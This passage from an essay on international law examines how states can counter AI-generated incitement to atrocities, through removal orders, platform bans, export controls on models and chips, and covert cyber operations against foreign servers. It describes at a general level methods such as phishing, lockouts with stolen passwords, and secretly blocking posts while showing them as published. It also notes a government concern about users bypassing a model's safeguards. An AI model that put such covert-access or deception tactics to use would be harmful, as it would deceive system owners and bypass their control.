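A block would help a state at risk most against a chatbot that talks directly to the state's population. It would do little against an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and posts the output on a popular platform. The state would then have to either persuade the platform to remove the posts or block the platform for everyone, even though people may need it to find out which roads are safe.

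### Orders to remove content worldwide

A platform that geoblocks a post hides it only in the country that objected, usually by checking each user's internet address. Users can get around this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Some governments have therefore asked platforms to delete posts everywhere.

The EU's highest court ruled twice in autumn 2019 on how far removal orders can reach. *Google v. CNIL* began when the French data protection authority ordered Google to remove certain search results about individuals from every version of its search engine, and fined it €100,000 for removing them only in Europe. The court held that EU law requires removal across the EU, along with measures that at least seriously discourage European users from finding the links another way. It also held that EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide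 removal, so a national authority could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

*Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* concerned a post that called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", among other insults. Austrian courts had found it defamatory. The EU court held that a national court may order a platform to remove such a post worldwide if the order respects international law, but it did not explain what international law allows. The order may also cover identical posts and "equivalent" ones, which carry essentially the same message in wording close enough for the platform to recognise them without making its own assessment.

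That condition matters a great deal for AI-written incitement. Filters can find copies of a slogan, and perhaps versions with a few words changed. But if a model has worded every post differently, someone would have to judge whether each one still carried the prohibited message, so a court order against one post could miss most of the campaign. An order to close the accounts behind the campaign would be more effective, but would also block their lawful posts.

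#### Australia's attempt

An Australian court has given the clearest rejection of a worldwide removal order. On April 15, 2024, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in Sydney. The next day, the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. X agreed to geoblock the posts in Australia. The regulator argued that this was not enough because many Australians use VPNs, and it obtained a temporary order requiring X to hide the posts from all users.

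Three weeks later, in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend the order. The law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the video from people in Australia. Justice Geoffrey Kennett accepted that the law applied to conduct abroad, and that Australians using VPNs counted as people in Australia. But he did not think parliament had meant to let one official decide what users throughout the world could see. He wrote that what X shows people in a particular country is ordinarily a matter for that country's government. Lawyers call this respect for other countries' authority the comity of nations.

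Experts for both sides agreed that no US court would enforce the order, and the video was also available on other sites. The Commissioner dropped the Federal Court case in June. The Conversation reported that X was meanwhile challenging the original notice before a tribunal.

Kennett also said that X could easily have justified deleting the posts worldwide. Other platforms had done so, and it would not have broken US law. A company may therefore choose to do something a government cannot order it to do.

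Kennett wrote that a temporary order affecting millions of unconnected people would need strong prospects of success, strong evidence of harm and good reason to expect it to work. The video showed an attack that was already over, so harm would be far easier to show for an AI system that was sending victims' addresses to armed men. An order against that system might still not work if the operator could switch to another service.

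A state at risk may not need a worldwide order. If the audience is inside its borders, geoblocking the posts there would keep most of that audience from seeing them. Worldwide removal becomes more important when fighters recruit in refugee camps across a border or raise money from supporters abroad.

Comity can also favour action. When a state at risk asks a company to hide incitement from its own population, the company can comply without imposing that government's choice on people in other countries. A third state making the same demand would be deciding what another country's people may read, so it would be in a much stronger position with that country's support. The argument becomes dangerous when the government of the state at risk is organising the killing, as in Myanmar in 2017, where respect for the local government's authority would have favoured the generals.

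#### Removal across borders by agreement

EU members have avoided some of these difficulties by agreeing on a procedure in advance. Under the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, an authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove such content within one hour. The service must block access in all member states. The regulation covers companies that offer their services in the EU, wherever they are based, and a company with no European office must name a legal representative in the EU.

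If a Spanish authority sends an order to a platform based in Ireland, it also sends a copy to the Irish authority. Irish officials then have 72 hours to check the order on their own initiative, and the platform or the person who posted the content can also request a check. If the officials find that the order seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental rights, it loses its effect and the platform must restore the post. The check normally comes after the removal, so it does not delay an urgent case.

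Unlike the Grok blocks, this regulation covers incitement, though to terrorism and not to atrocity crimes as such. Terrorist offences under EU law include killings meant to seriously intimidate a population, so a call for a massacre might qualify. But the regulation covers services that store material for their users and make it available to the public. It could be used against a platform that carries AI-written posts, but probably not against the AI service that generates them. It also has no force outside the EU, and most places with recent mass killings have no similar arrangement with their neighbours.

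#### Brazil's suspension of X

A large country can block a platform when the company ignores its courts, as Brazil did with X. In 2024, Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts of people under investigation for spreading false claims and attacking democratic institutions. X refused and closed its office in Brazil, which left the court with nobody local to hold responsible. On August 30, Moraes suspended X nationwide because it had disobeyed his orders, had not paid its fines and had not named a legal representative. Anyone who used a VPN to reach X risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000.

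More than 20 million Brazilians lost access to X. The court also froze the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk controls through SpaceX, and used them to collect part of the money X owed. X briefly reappeared in mid-September after changing network providers, until the new provider helped Brazil restore the block. X eventually blocked the user accounts at issue, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais. It came back on October 8, after 39 days.

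The suspension worked because Brazil was one of X's largest markets and Musk had other business there. A small country at war has much less leverage over a company. The suspension also lasted 39 days, and most of the killing in Rwanda took less time than that. The case is a precedent for making a company obey a court more than for acting against mass atrocities, because the accounts at issue were part of a bitter domestic dispute over where political speech ends and an attack on democracy begins.

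### The American response

Many platforms are American companies, so foreign removal orders often need the help of American courts, which is hard to get. A 2010 US law bars courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that give speech less protection than US law does. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove a company's websites from search results worldwide in a dispute over trade secrets. A few months later, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. Canada could still penalise Google in Canada, so Google faced different rules in the two countries.

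A similar dispute followed the Brazilian orders. In February 2025, the video site Rumble and Donald Trump's media company asked a Florida court to stop Moraes from applying his orders to them in the United States. The judge saw no need to step in yet, because Brazil had not delivered the orders through the proper treaty channels, so the companies did not have to obey them, and nobody was trying to enforce them in the United States.

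The Trump administration has gone beyond refusing to help and has penalized foreign officials it accuses of censorship. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would deny visas to foreign nationals responsible for censoring speech that the US Constitution protects. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the policy's history in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), including an internal memo whose examples of censorship were fining platforms over content moderation demands and threatening people with arrest for their posts. In July 2025, the State Department revoked the visas of Brazilian Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes, several of his colleagues and members of their families. The Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Moraes later that month and lifted them in December.

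The policy then widened from officials to people who study or report online abuse. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking EU transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month he barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties over illegal content. The others worked for private organisations: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse get posts removed. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and another court temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

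A coalition of about 500 researchers and organisations in 47 countries sued over the policy in March 2026. On July 14, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended it. He found that the coalition was likely to show that the policy punished people for their views, in breach of the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. The coalition's director said the ruling would stop the government from using immigration threats to intimidate researchers, in a reaction published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers worked on the case. The order is temporary and does not finally decide whether the policy is lawful, so in late 2026 foreign researchers had some protection but no settled right to do this work without risking their visas.

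All this could make it harder to act against incitement. Companies often learn about dangerous posts from outside researchers and local groups, and the judge noted that some of the coalition's foreign members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking publicly. A regulator considering a worldwide order also has to expect American retaliation. A narrow order is less likely to provoke it, because US law does not protect speech that is meant to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An order against an explicit call to attack a village tomorrow would be hard to describe as censorship of protected speech.

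### Cutting off models and chips

A state can also put pressure on an operator by restricting its access to things it needs, for instance through sanctions. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, then restored them about a week later after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A European decision had interrupted an Indian company's use of American software. But a state must identify an operator before sanctioning it, and sanctions are less effective against an operator with its own server, like the Moscow centre that the United States sanctioned in 2024.

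#### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The United States showed on June 12, 2026 how quickly it can cut off a model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the government treated access to the models as an export that needed a licence, even for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

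The US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended because it worried that people could bypass the model's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software, not because of incitement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

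On June 26, the government allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as DW reported, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

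The legal basis for the order is doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

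To stop an operator, the government that controls the supplier can apparently get a model switched off around the world within hours, without the host state's help or breaking into a server. That would be fast enough to matter even in a crisis like Rwanda's. However, few states have this power, and this order was extremely blunt. Anthropic said the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, who could have included translators and aid workers in a conflict zone.

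An order to close one operator's account would avoid most of that harm and be easier for a company to carry out. It would still need a legal basis. The military intelligence rule might cover a campaign run by Russia's GRU, but not one run by a militia in a country outside the rule. The order also wouldn't stop an operator using an open-weight model, who would have no account to close.

#### The November 2026 rule on chips

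The United States also controls much of the supply of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best ones had been renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI.

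Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A foreign owner who later resells the chips or starts using them for such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already serve these customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

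That threat shows how the United States can enforce a rule in countries where its officials have no authority. For example, it can stop the owner of a data centre in Malaysia from buying the next generation of chips, which for a large data centre may be almost as serious as having its machines shut down.

Like the June order, the rule is not aimed at incitement and would do little to stop it. It counts computing as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A company training a leading model needs far more than that, but a propaganda network can run a small open-weight model on one machine. The rule also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on what it does with the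 chips. Myanmar and Sudan are under US arms embargoes, so a hospital network in either country that wanted to rent a very large amount of computing would face the same restriction as the army.

A government could write a narrower rule denying computing power to operators whom a credible body had linked to atrocity crimes. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities, and some operators would evade the rule by using false names or hijacking other people's machines. The rule would be most useful against an operator who needed many chips at once, for example to hold live conversations with hundreds of thousands of people. A state at risk of atrocities would normally have to ask Washington to apply the rule, since it makes no advanced chips.

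## May a state disable a system on foreign servers without consent?

Most governments that have published a view would probably say that a state breaks international law if it disables a computer system in another country without permission or a recognised excuse. The excuse governments discuss most, a countermeasure, is available only against a state that has itself broken the law, so it does not cover action against a host state that is unaware of what is running in one of its data centres. The United Kingdom reads the rules more permissively, and in 2016 the United States deleted Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries outside the war zone.

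### Force and intervention

The UN Charter's ban on force covers cyber operations that do as much harm as a physical attack. CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, from a NATO-affiliated research centre's collection of government statements, gives the example of an operation that badly damages a power station and causes a blackout of several hours. Locking an operator out of a rented server, or deleting the model on it, would not count as force under that test.

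The rule of non-intervention can apply to much milder measures. The ICJ explained the rule in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about US support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. An intervention is unlawful only if it concerns something each state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. Arming and training the Contras met both conditions.

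Deleting one customer's files would rarely meet the tests for unlawful intervention. The host government may not notice, and nobody is pressing it to change a policy. Repeatedly taking servers offline until the host rewrote its laws on online speech could meet them. The African Union defines coercion fairly broadly in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State", and adds that an attempt can be unlawful even if it fails. But a host government that runs an incitement campaign itself has little basis to complain of interference in its own affairs, since no state is free to incite genocide.

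### Is sovereignty itself a rule?

An operation may violate the host state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory, even if it neither uses force nor coerces anyone. Governments disagree about whether that violation alone makes the operation unlawful.

Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific ban on cyber activity from the principle of sovereignty, beyond the rule of non-intervention. The UK still treats sovereignty as a guiding principle rather than a rule that a state can break, with some support from the United States, according to *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, ComplexDiscovery's summary of a study of NATO members' positions in early 2026. On the British view, a state could enter a foreign server and delete a militia's model without breaking international law, as long as it did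 not use force or coerce the host state.

France takes nearly the opposite view. Its armed forces ministry stated in September 2019 that a foreign state may breach French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems without authorisation, or by using digital means to produce effects on French territory. French practice has been less strict. Less than two weeks earlier, the gendarmerie had announced that it had taken over a server in France that controlled Retadup, a malicious program on some 850,000 computers, many of them in Latin America. When those computers contacted the server, it sent a command that made the program delete itself. Nobody seems to have complained, perhaps because the removal benefited the computers' owners.

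The AU's position, which its Peace and Security Council adopted in January 2024, is the strictest. The AU holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state is unlawful, however little harm it does. It also rejects the argument that a state may enforce the law on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, which is roughly the argument for disabling an incitement system. It worries that in practice only the most powerful states would have such a right. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) sides with the AU. It explains that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of the law on cyber operations, held that spying on a foreign network breaches sovereignty only if it has harmful effects there.

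New Zealand has moved closer to the British position. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand's updated 2025 statement allows "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against malicious cyber actors abroad. That could cover locking a militia out of a server. But the statement is about defence against harmful cyber activity, and it is unclear whether New Zealand would count someone who posts calls for murder as a malicious cyber actor.

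The NATO study found that most members treat sovereignty as a rule, and that they would probably overlook operations with negligible effects and condemn those that cause substantial harm. The harm from wiping a rented server falls between these. A cautious government should assume that wiping one would breach the host state's sovereignty, and look for a legal excuse before acting.

### What the host state owes its neighbours

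Sovereignty also gives the host state duties. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court said every state has an obligation, which lawyers call due diligence, "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

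The same judgment also went against Britain. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, arguing that it needed to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its own duties, but it imposed no penalty beyond declaring the violation. A state that entered a foreign server without consent to stop a crime, or to save evidence of it, would be making much the same argument the Court rejected.

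A state meets its due diligence duty by making a reasonable effort, even if the effort fails. The AU says a host state cannot be presumed to know about harmful activity just because the computers are on its territory, and that its duty depends on its technical and financial means. Austria adds that a state need not monitor its networks all the time, but once it knows about harmful activity it must at least tell the victim. In Austria's example, a government is told that criminals on its territory have encrypted another country's foreign ministry files, but it rejects the claim and refuses to investigate. The government breaches its duty by refusing, even if it had nothing to do with the attack.

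Calls for killing in a neighbouring country would probably count as acts against that country's rights, so the duty should apply to them too. However, the UK and the United States say the duty has not yet become a legal obligation in cyberspace, and CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* lists Israel among the states that treat it as a voluntary norm. A state that takes this view cannot later accuse a host state of breaching the duty by failing to act.

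### Consent

A host state's consent removes the sovereignty problem, provided it comes from someone with authority to give it and the operation stays within the terms of that consent. The data centre's owner cannot consent on the state's behalf but can usually end the customer's contract, which may make an operation unnecessary.

African Union members have given a kind of consent in advance. Article 4(h) of the Union's founding treaty lets it intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Only the Assembly of heads of state can order an intervention, so a member cannot use the article to act alone. The Assembly has never ordered one. The article applies only to member states, so it would not cover a server in Europe.

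### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaching international law. The injured state must first be able to attribute a breach to the state it is acting against. It must call on that state to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate and may not involve force. It must also be reversible as far as possible and end once the other state complies.

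CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* quotes several governments that would relax the procedure. Austria, Costa Rica and the Czech Republic would let a state skip advance notice when the situation is urgent or notice would defeat the purpose of the operation. An operator who is warned, for example, can copy the model elsewhere. Canada requires reasonable grounds to believe that the accused state is responsible, but not the evidence a court would need. A state that is mistaken about who is responsible is still liable for its own unlawful act.

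Erasing a model does not fit the conditions for a countermeasure well. A countermeasure is supposed to put pressure on the host government, but erasing the model ends the incitement whether or not that government acts. Erasure may also be irreversible, unless the operator has a copy of the weights. Locking the operator out and offering to restore the server once the host government takes charge of it would be easier to defend. A countermeasure also excuses only conduct toward the state in breach, so if the operation damages computers in another country, that country can still complain.

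Breaking into a well-protected system can take months, so an intelligence agency that wants to act quickly will want access before a crisis. But Austria says the law on countermeasures does not justify exploiting weaknesses in foreign networks, or planting destructive code in them, before the other state has done anything wrong.

#### Can a state that is not injured take them?

The state at risk may not have the skills to break into a foreign server, so it matters whether a stronger state can lawfully do it instead. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that only the victims of Nicaragua's alleged wrongs, not the United States, could have taken countermeasures. But the case involved force, and James Crawford, who led the UN's work on state responsibility, thought the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked for help.

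In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue reviewed statements published by 33 governments up to June 2025. Eleven addressed countermeasures by uninjured states, and six clearly supported some form of them: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. France rejected them, and Canada thought there was too little state practice or legal conviction to support them. Delerue notes that governments often confuse the argument that the victim has asked for help with the argument that some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, are owed to every state, so any state may respond to a breach.

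Austria uses the second argument and gives an online campaign as its example. A state that publicly calls for violence against an ethnic or religious group, intending to destroy that group, may be inciting genocide, and other states could then take countermeasures, especially if the directly injured state has asked for help. This is the most explicit support any of these governments gives for acting against online incitement. Austria warns that proportionality would considerably limit the response. The example also depends on the campaign meeting the definition of incitement to genocide. In its November 2026 judgment, the ICJ was not satisfied that the Myanmar military's Facebook posts met that definition.

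Six governments are not enough to make a rule of customary law, and Delerue found that no state had publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure. Dias (2024) concludes in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that uninjured states may not take countermeasures, but may help the injured state take them if the help itself is lawful. An ally could therefore lend software and specialists while the state at risk decides whether to act and bears responsibility for the operation. The Pentagon suggested roughly this arrangement in 1995, when it proposed that Burundi jam a hostile radio station with American equipment.

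| | Does an unauthorised operation breach sovereignty? | Is due diligence binding? | May uninjured states take countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, unless it also breaks another rule | Not yet in cyberspace | Unclear |
| France | It may, even through unauthorised access alone | Yes | No |
| African Union | Yes, whatever the harm | Yes, within the host's means | Takes no position on countermeasures |
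| Austria | Depends on the effects, but even spying may | Yes | Yes, for breaches such as genocide |

### Necessity

Necessity can excuse an unlawful act against a state that has done nothing wrong. Under the conditions the International Law Commission set out in 2001, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community, and the acting state must not have contributed to the emergency.

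The Commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. After other attempts to contain the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside its waters, to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Courts have been reluctant to accept the excuse. In 1997, the ICJ rejected Hungary's claim that environmental dangers justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, because the dangers were uncertain and not imminent, and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

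A planned massacre is clearly a grave danger to an essential interest of the state at risk. It is much harder to show that a cyber operation is the only way to prevent it, because the acting state could often call the host government or the hosting company, or ask platforms to remove the posts. A state that has not tried these would need to explain why there was no time. It would also have to show that switching off the server would protect people, even if only for the few hours they need to escape.

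### A right of humanitarian intervention?

*Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention* (Leveringhaus, 2021) defines humanitarian intervention as the use of military force inside another state, without its consent, because that state is abusing its people systematically and on a large scale. The UK is one of the few states that claim a legal right to do this. When it joined air strikes on Syria in April 2018, after a chemical attack on civilians, it set out three conditions: convincing and generally accepted evidence of extreme suffering on a large scale, no practicable alternative, and force that is necessary and proportionate. The Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, declared in 2000 that no such right exists.

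Most governments deny that a state may bomb airfields to stop an atrocity, so they have no reason to accept the argument that it may therefore switch off a foreign server. The UK doesn't need that argument, because it considers an operation without force or coercion lawful anyway. The doctrine behind the argument, humanitarian intervention, is also a poor fit for a country that merely hosts a rented server, because, like the responsibility to protect (R2P), it is aimed at governments that abuse their own people.

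### Neilsen's case for cyber humanitarian interventions

The political theorist Rhiannon Neilsen has made the fullest moral case for using cyber operations against atrocities. *Coding protection* is about these operations, which she calls "cyber humanitarian interventions". They are meant to disrupt potential perpetrators' "means and motivations", as CISAC's *Algorithms & Atrocities* (2024) puts it, and can include online advertising and propaganda as well as hacking. In an early version of the argument, in UNSW Canberra's *Meet the Presenters*, she objects that existing humanitarian technology is too passive. Satellite images mostly document atrocities for later trials, and phone apps rely on people in danger to protect themselves.

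Neilsen (2023), in *Cyber Intelligence and Influence*, defends a type of operation in which a government's hackers might, for example, break into the network of a regime planning an extermination camp. They would alter the blueprints, cancel deliveries and send subordinates slightly contradictory orders, while making sure that anyone monitoring the network saw nothing unusual. This might not stop the killing, but it could delay it long enough for diplomats or other governments to act.

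She gives four reasons for thinking this permissible. Secretly changing plans is likely to work better than stealing or deleting them, which would alert the regime. Most of the people who read the false orders are involved in the crime. The operation does less harm than broad sanctions or an invasion, and it costs less. She accepts the operation only when honest efforts, such as diplomacy and public pressure, no longer seem likely to succeed alone.

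Disabling an AI system would be sabotage in Neilsen's terms, which this essay leaves aside, but her method suggests an alternative. Hackers could leave the system running and block its posts while the operator's screen shows them as published. Neilsen cites a US Army computer scientist who confirms that it is technically possible to make a sender believe a message has gone when it has not. The main weakness of switching the system off is that the operator can move it to another server, and an operator who thinks the campaign is working has no reason to do that. The deception probably wouldn't last long, because someone would notice that nobody was replying.

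#### Deception

Neilsen agrees that deception is normally wrong, and her defence of it depends on who is deceived. False orders inside a regime's network would deceive people helping to plan the killing. A propaganda system addresses the public, so hackers who rewrote its posts would deceive ordinary readers, many of whom have done nothing wrong. Blocking the posts avoids this. Neilsen leaves open whether governments may run disinformation campaigns on social media to deter perpetrators.

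She also warns that fighters who discover that an order to lay down their arms was fake may ignore a real one later. She would therefore forbid impersonating a head of state, even with a convincing deepfake, but would allow impersonating lower-ranking officials. That distinction works for an army, but in a militia the only person who can call off an attack may be a local commander with no official rank. It would make more sense to forbid impersonating whoever has that power.

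#### Spillover

An operation can also harm people who have nothing to do with the campaign. CCDCOE's *Scenario 19* describes an imaginary country whose security agents spread hatred of a minority from government servers. Hackers from the minority's armed group attack the servers with ransomware, which also disables hospital systems. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released a destructive program called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and did damage that the US government put at more than $10 billion.

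Using stolen passwords to lock one customer out of a rented server is far less likely to affect other systems than releasing self-copying software. Even so, one physical machine often serves many customers, and the acting state may not know who they are. Neilsen identifies another kind of spillover, in which an ally's spies find and believe the false information. She recommends telling allies in advance, or at least warning them which systems not to trust, although each additional person who knows might reveal the operation.

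#### Escalation

Neilsen admits that perpetrators who discover the deception might speed up the killing, out of anger or because they think they have little time left. The host state may also retaliate. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Jan Kallberg makes a similar case for humanitarian cyber operations but calls cyber counter-attacks "inevitable". He thinks Russia could not fairly complain of an operation to collect evidence of its crimes in Ukraine, because such an operation does no damage. A state that disables a server could not use that defence. Brazil worries that attackers can disguise where an operation comes from, so a government acting in a hurry may hit the wrong country.

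Her argument is moral, and it is hard to reconcile with the law. Countermeasures normally require notice, but the operations she describes depend on secrecy. She suggests that governments could tell their own public afterwards if that would not endanger anyone. That would be too late for the host state to object or point out a mistake.

### The operation against Islamic State's media

In November 2016, US Cyber Command launched Operation Glowing Symphony, an attack on the online media network of Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held parts of Iraq and Syria. According to a 2019 NPR report, the team got in partly through a phishing email and found that the group managed nearly all of its output through about ten accounts and servers. The team then used stolen passwords to lock out the administrators and delete their files.

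Much of the material was on commercial servers outside Iraq and Syria. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that officials had argued fiercely about whether to tell the host countries, including European allies such as Germany. The State Department, the CIA and the FBI feared that acting secretly would damage cooperation with those governments on intelligence and policing. The Pentagon thought notification was unnecessary and might lead to a leak. The Post's sources said the planners had found material in about 35 countries. The United States notified about 15 of them and acted in only five or six.

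Accounts of the results differ. The New York Times reported in June 2017 that the videos disappeared at first, but that officials later found Islamic State had restored them or moved them to other servers. Cyber Command's review, which the National Security Archive obtained in 2020, was more positive. General Paul Nakasone, who led the task force, told NPR that the group's media operation was much weaker six months later. By then the team had moved on to causing problems that looked like ordinary technical trouble, such as slow connections and failed logins. Islamic State was also losing territory in the same months, including most of Mosul, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from hacking.

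Police working with the host states' consent did not stop the group's propaganda either. In April 2018, authorities in Europe and North America seized servers used by the group's Amaq news agency in the Netherlands, Canada and the United States. Amaq went on publishing, but the police collected evidence they could use to find the people behind it, and no host state had reason to complain.

Glowing Symphony shows that a capable state can remove one operator's files from foreign commercial servers without shutting down whole data centres. It is weaker as a legal precedent, because the United States was already at war with Islamic State, had many allies in that war, and never publicly explained what entitled it to act in each host country. The argument over notification also suggests that US officials gave some weight to the host states' wishes.

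### One campaign, three kinds of host

Suppose an armed group rents four servers under a false name and runs an open-weight model on them. The model writes thousands of posts in the local language of a neighbouring country, telling young men there to kill members of a minority in named villages on the next market day. Investigators from that country, the state at risk, trace the servers and want to disable them without using force. The answers below assume that sovereignty is a rule of international law that a state can breach. On the British view, the state at risk would need a legal excuse only if the operation coerced the state hosting the servers.

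| Justification | Host is unaware | Host knows and refuses to act | Host runs the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Likely, if someone asks | Refused | Refused |
| Countermeasure by the state at risk | No, the host has broken no rule | Yes, if due diligence is binding and the host could have acted | Yes, if the state can prove who is behind it |
| Countermeasure by an uninjured state | No | Disputed | Disputed, with more support if it is incitement to genocide |
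| Necessity | Only if there is no time to reach the host or the company | Possible, if platforms and the company can't help in time | Possible, but a countermeasure is easier to justify |
| Humanitarian intervention | No | Very weak | Very weak, unless the host is attacking its own people |

#### The host is unaware

The armed group's posts are not acts of the host state, and a state does not breach its duty of due diligence by failing to stop something it neither knew nor had reason to know about. The host has therefore committed no breach that would justify a countermeasure. The state at risk should send the host its evidence and ask for help. If the host agrees, its police or the hosting company may be able to disconnect the machines within the hour, which is quicker than most hacking operations and preserves the records.

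The state at risk can turn to a plea of necessity only when neither the host government nor the company responds. If the market opens at dawn and neither has answered by midnight, the state has a serious argument for locking the group out until one does. It should tell the host government immediately afterwards. The argument would be much weaker if the state had known about the servers for a week and waited.

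#### The host knows and refuses to act

If the host has the evidence and could disconnect the servers but does nothing, it has probably breached its duty of due diligence, and the state at risk can take countermeasures. But a poor state that lacks the technical staff to find the machines may have done all that the AU's version of the duty requires. Claiming that the constitution protects the posts, as the host does in CCDCOE's scenario, is a weaker excuse when the posts name villages and a date.

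Before acting, the state at risk should repeat its demand and, unless this would give the group time to escape, say what it will do. Suspending the four servers is roughly proportionate to the danger, but shutting down the data centre would not be. Suspension would also need to remain a means of pressure on the host, so the state should offer to hand back control as soon as the host agrees to deal with the group.

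A distant ally has less freedom to act. Costa Rica holds that an ally may take countermeasures at the victim's request, but France disagrees. The ally could instead lend its specialists to the state at risk. If there is a serious risk of genocide, the host's refusal may also breach its duty to prevent genocide, which it owes to every party to the Genocide Convention. In Austria's view, that breach might let the ally respond in its own right, although Austria's example is a state that incites genocide, not one that fails to stop others.

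#### The host runs the system itself

If the host state's intelligence service writes the instructions, the campaign is the host state's act. The state at risk can then take countermeasures in response to the incitement itself, without having to show that the host failed in its duty of due diligence. It must be able to prove the host's involvement, which can be difficult when the posts come from invented people and a front company pays for the servers. Calls for killing would not normally amount to an armed attack that justifies self-defence, but that could change if the host were also sending fighters across the border.

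An uninjured state would have Austria's support if the posts directly called for the minority's destruction and the host intended that destruction. Posts that called only for expulsion would not be incitement to genocide. In that case, the uninjured state would need to show that the host had breached some other obligation owed to all states, or act at the victim's request.

The legal position changes again if the minority lives in the host state. No neighbouring country is then directly injured, and the duty of due diligence does not apply because it protects other states. Outsiders would have to rely on the disputed right to respond to breaches such as genocide, or on the British doctrine of humanitarian intervention. They would also be entering a government's own system, which carries the greatest risk of retaliation and may share a network with a ministry of health.

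## How could a power to intervene be abused, and what would limit it?

A state with the power to act against foreign AI systems could invent a danger, keep acting after the danger has passed, or treat ordinary critics as inciters. Even a well-meaning state could silence the wrong people or destroy evidence of crimes. Some proposed safeguards work within hours, but those mostly limit the damage an intervention does. Checking whether the acting state is telling the truth usually takes longer.

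### Genocide as a pretext

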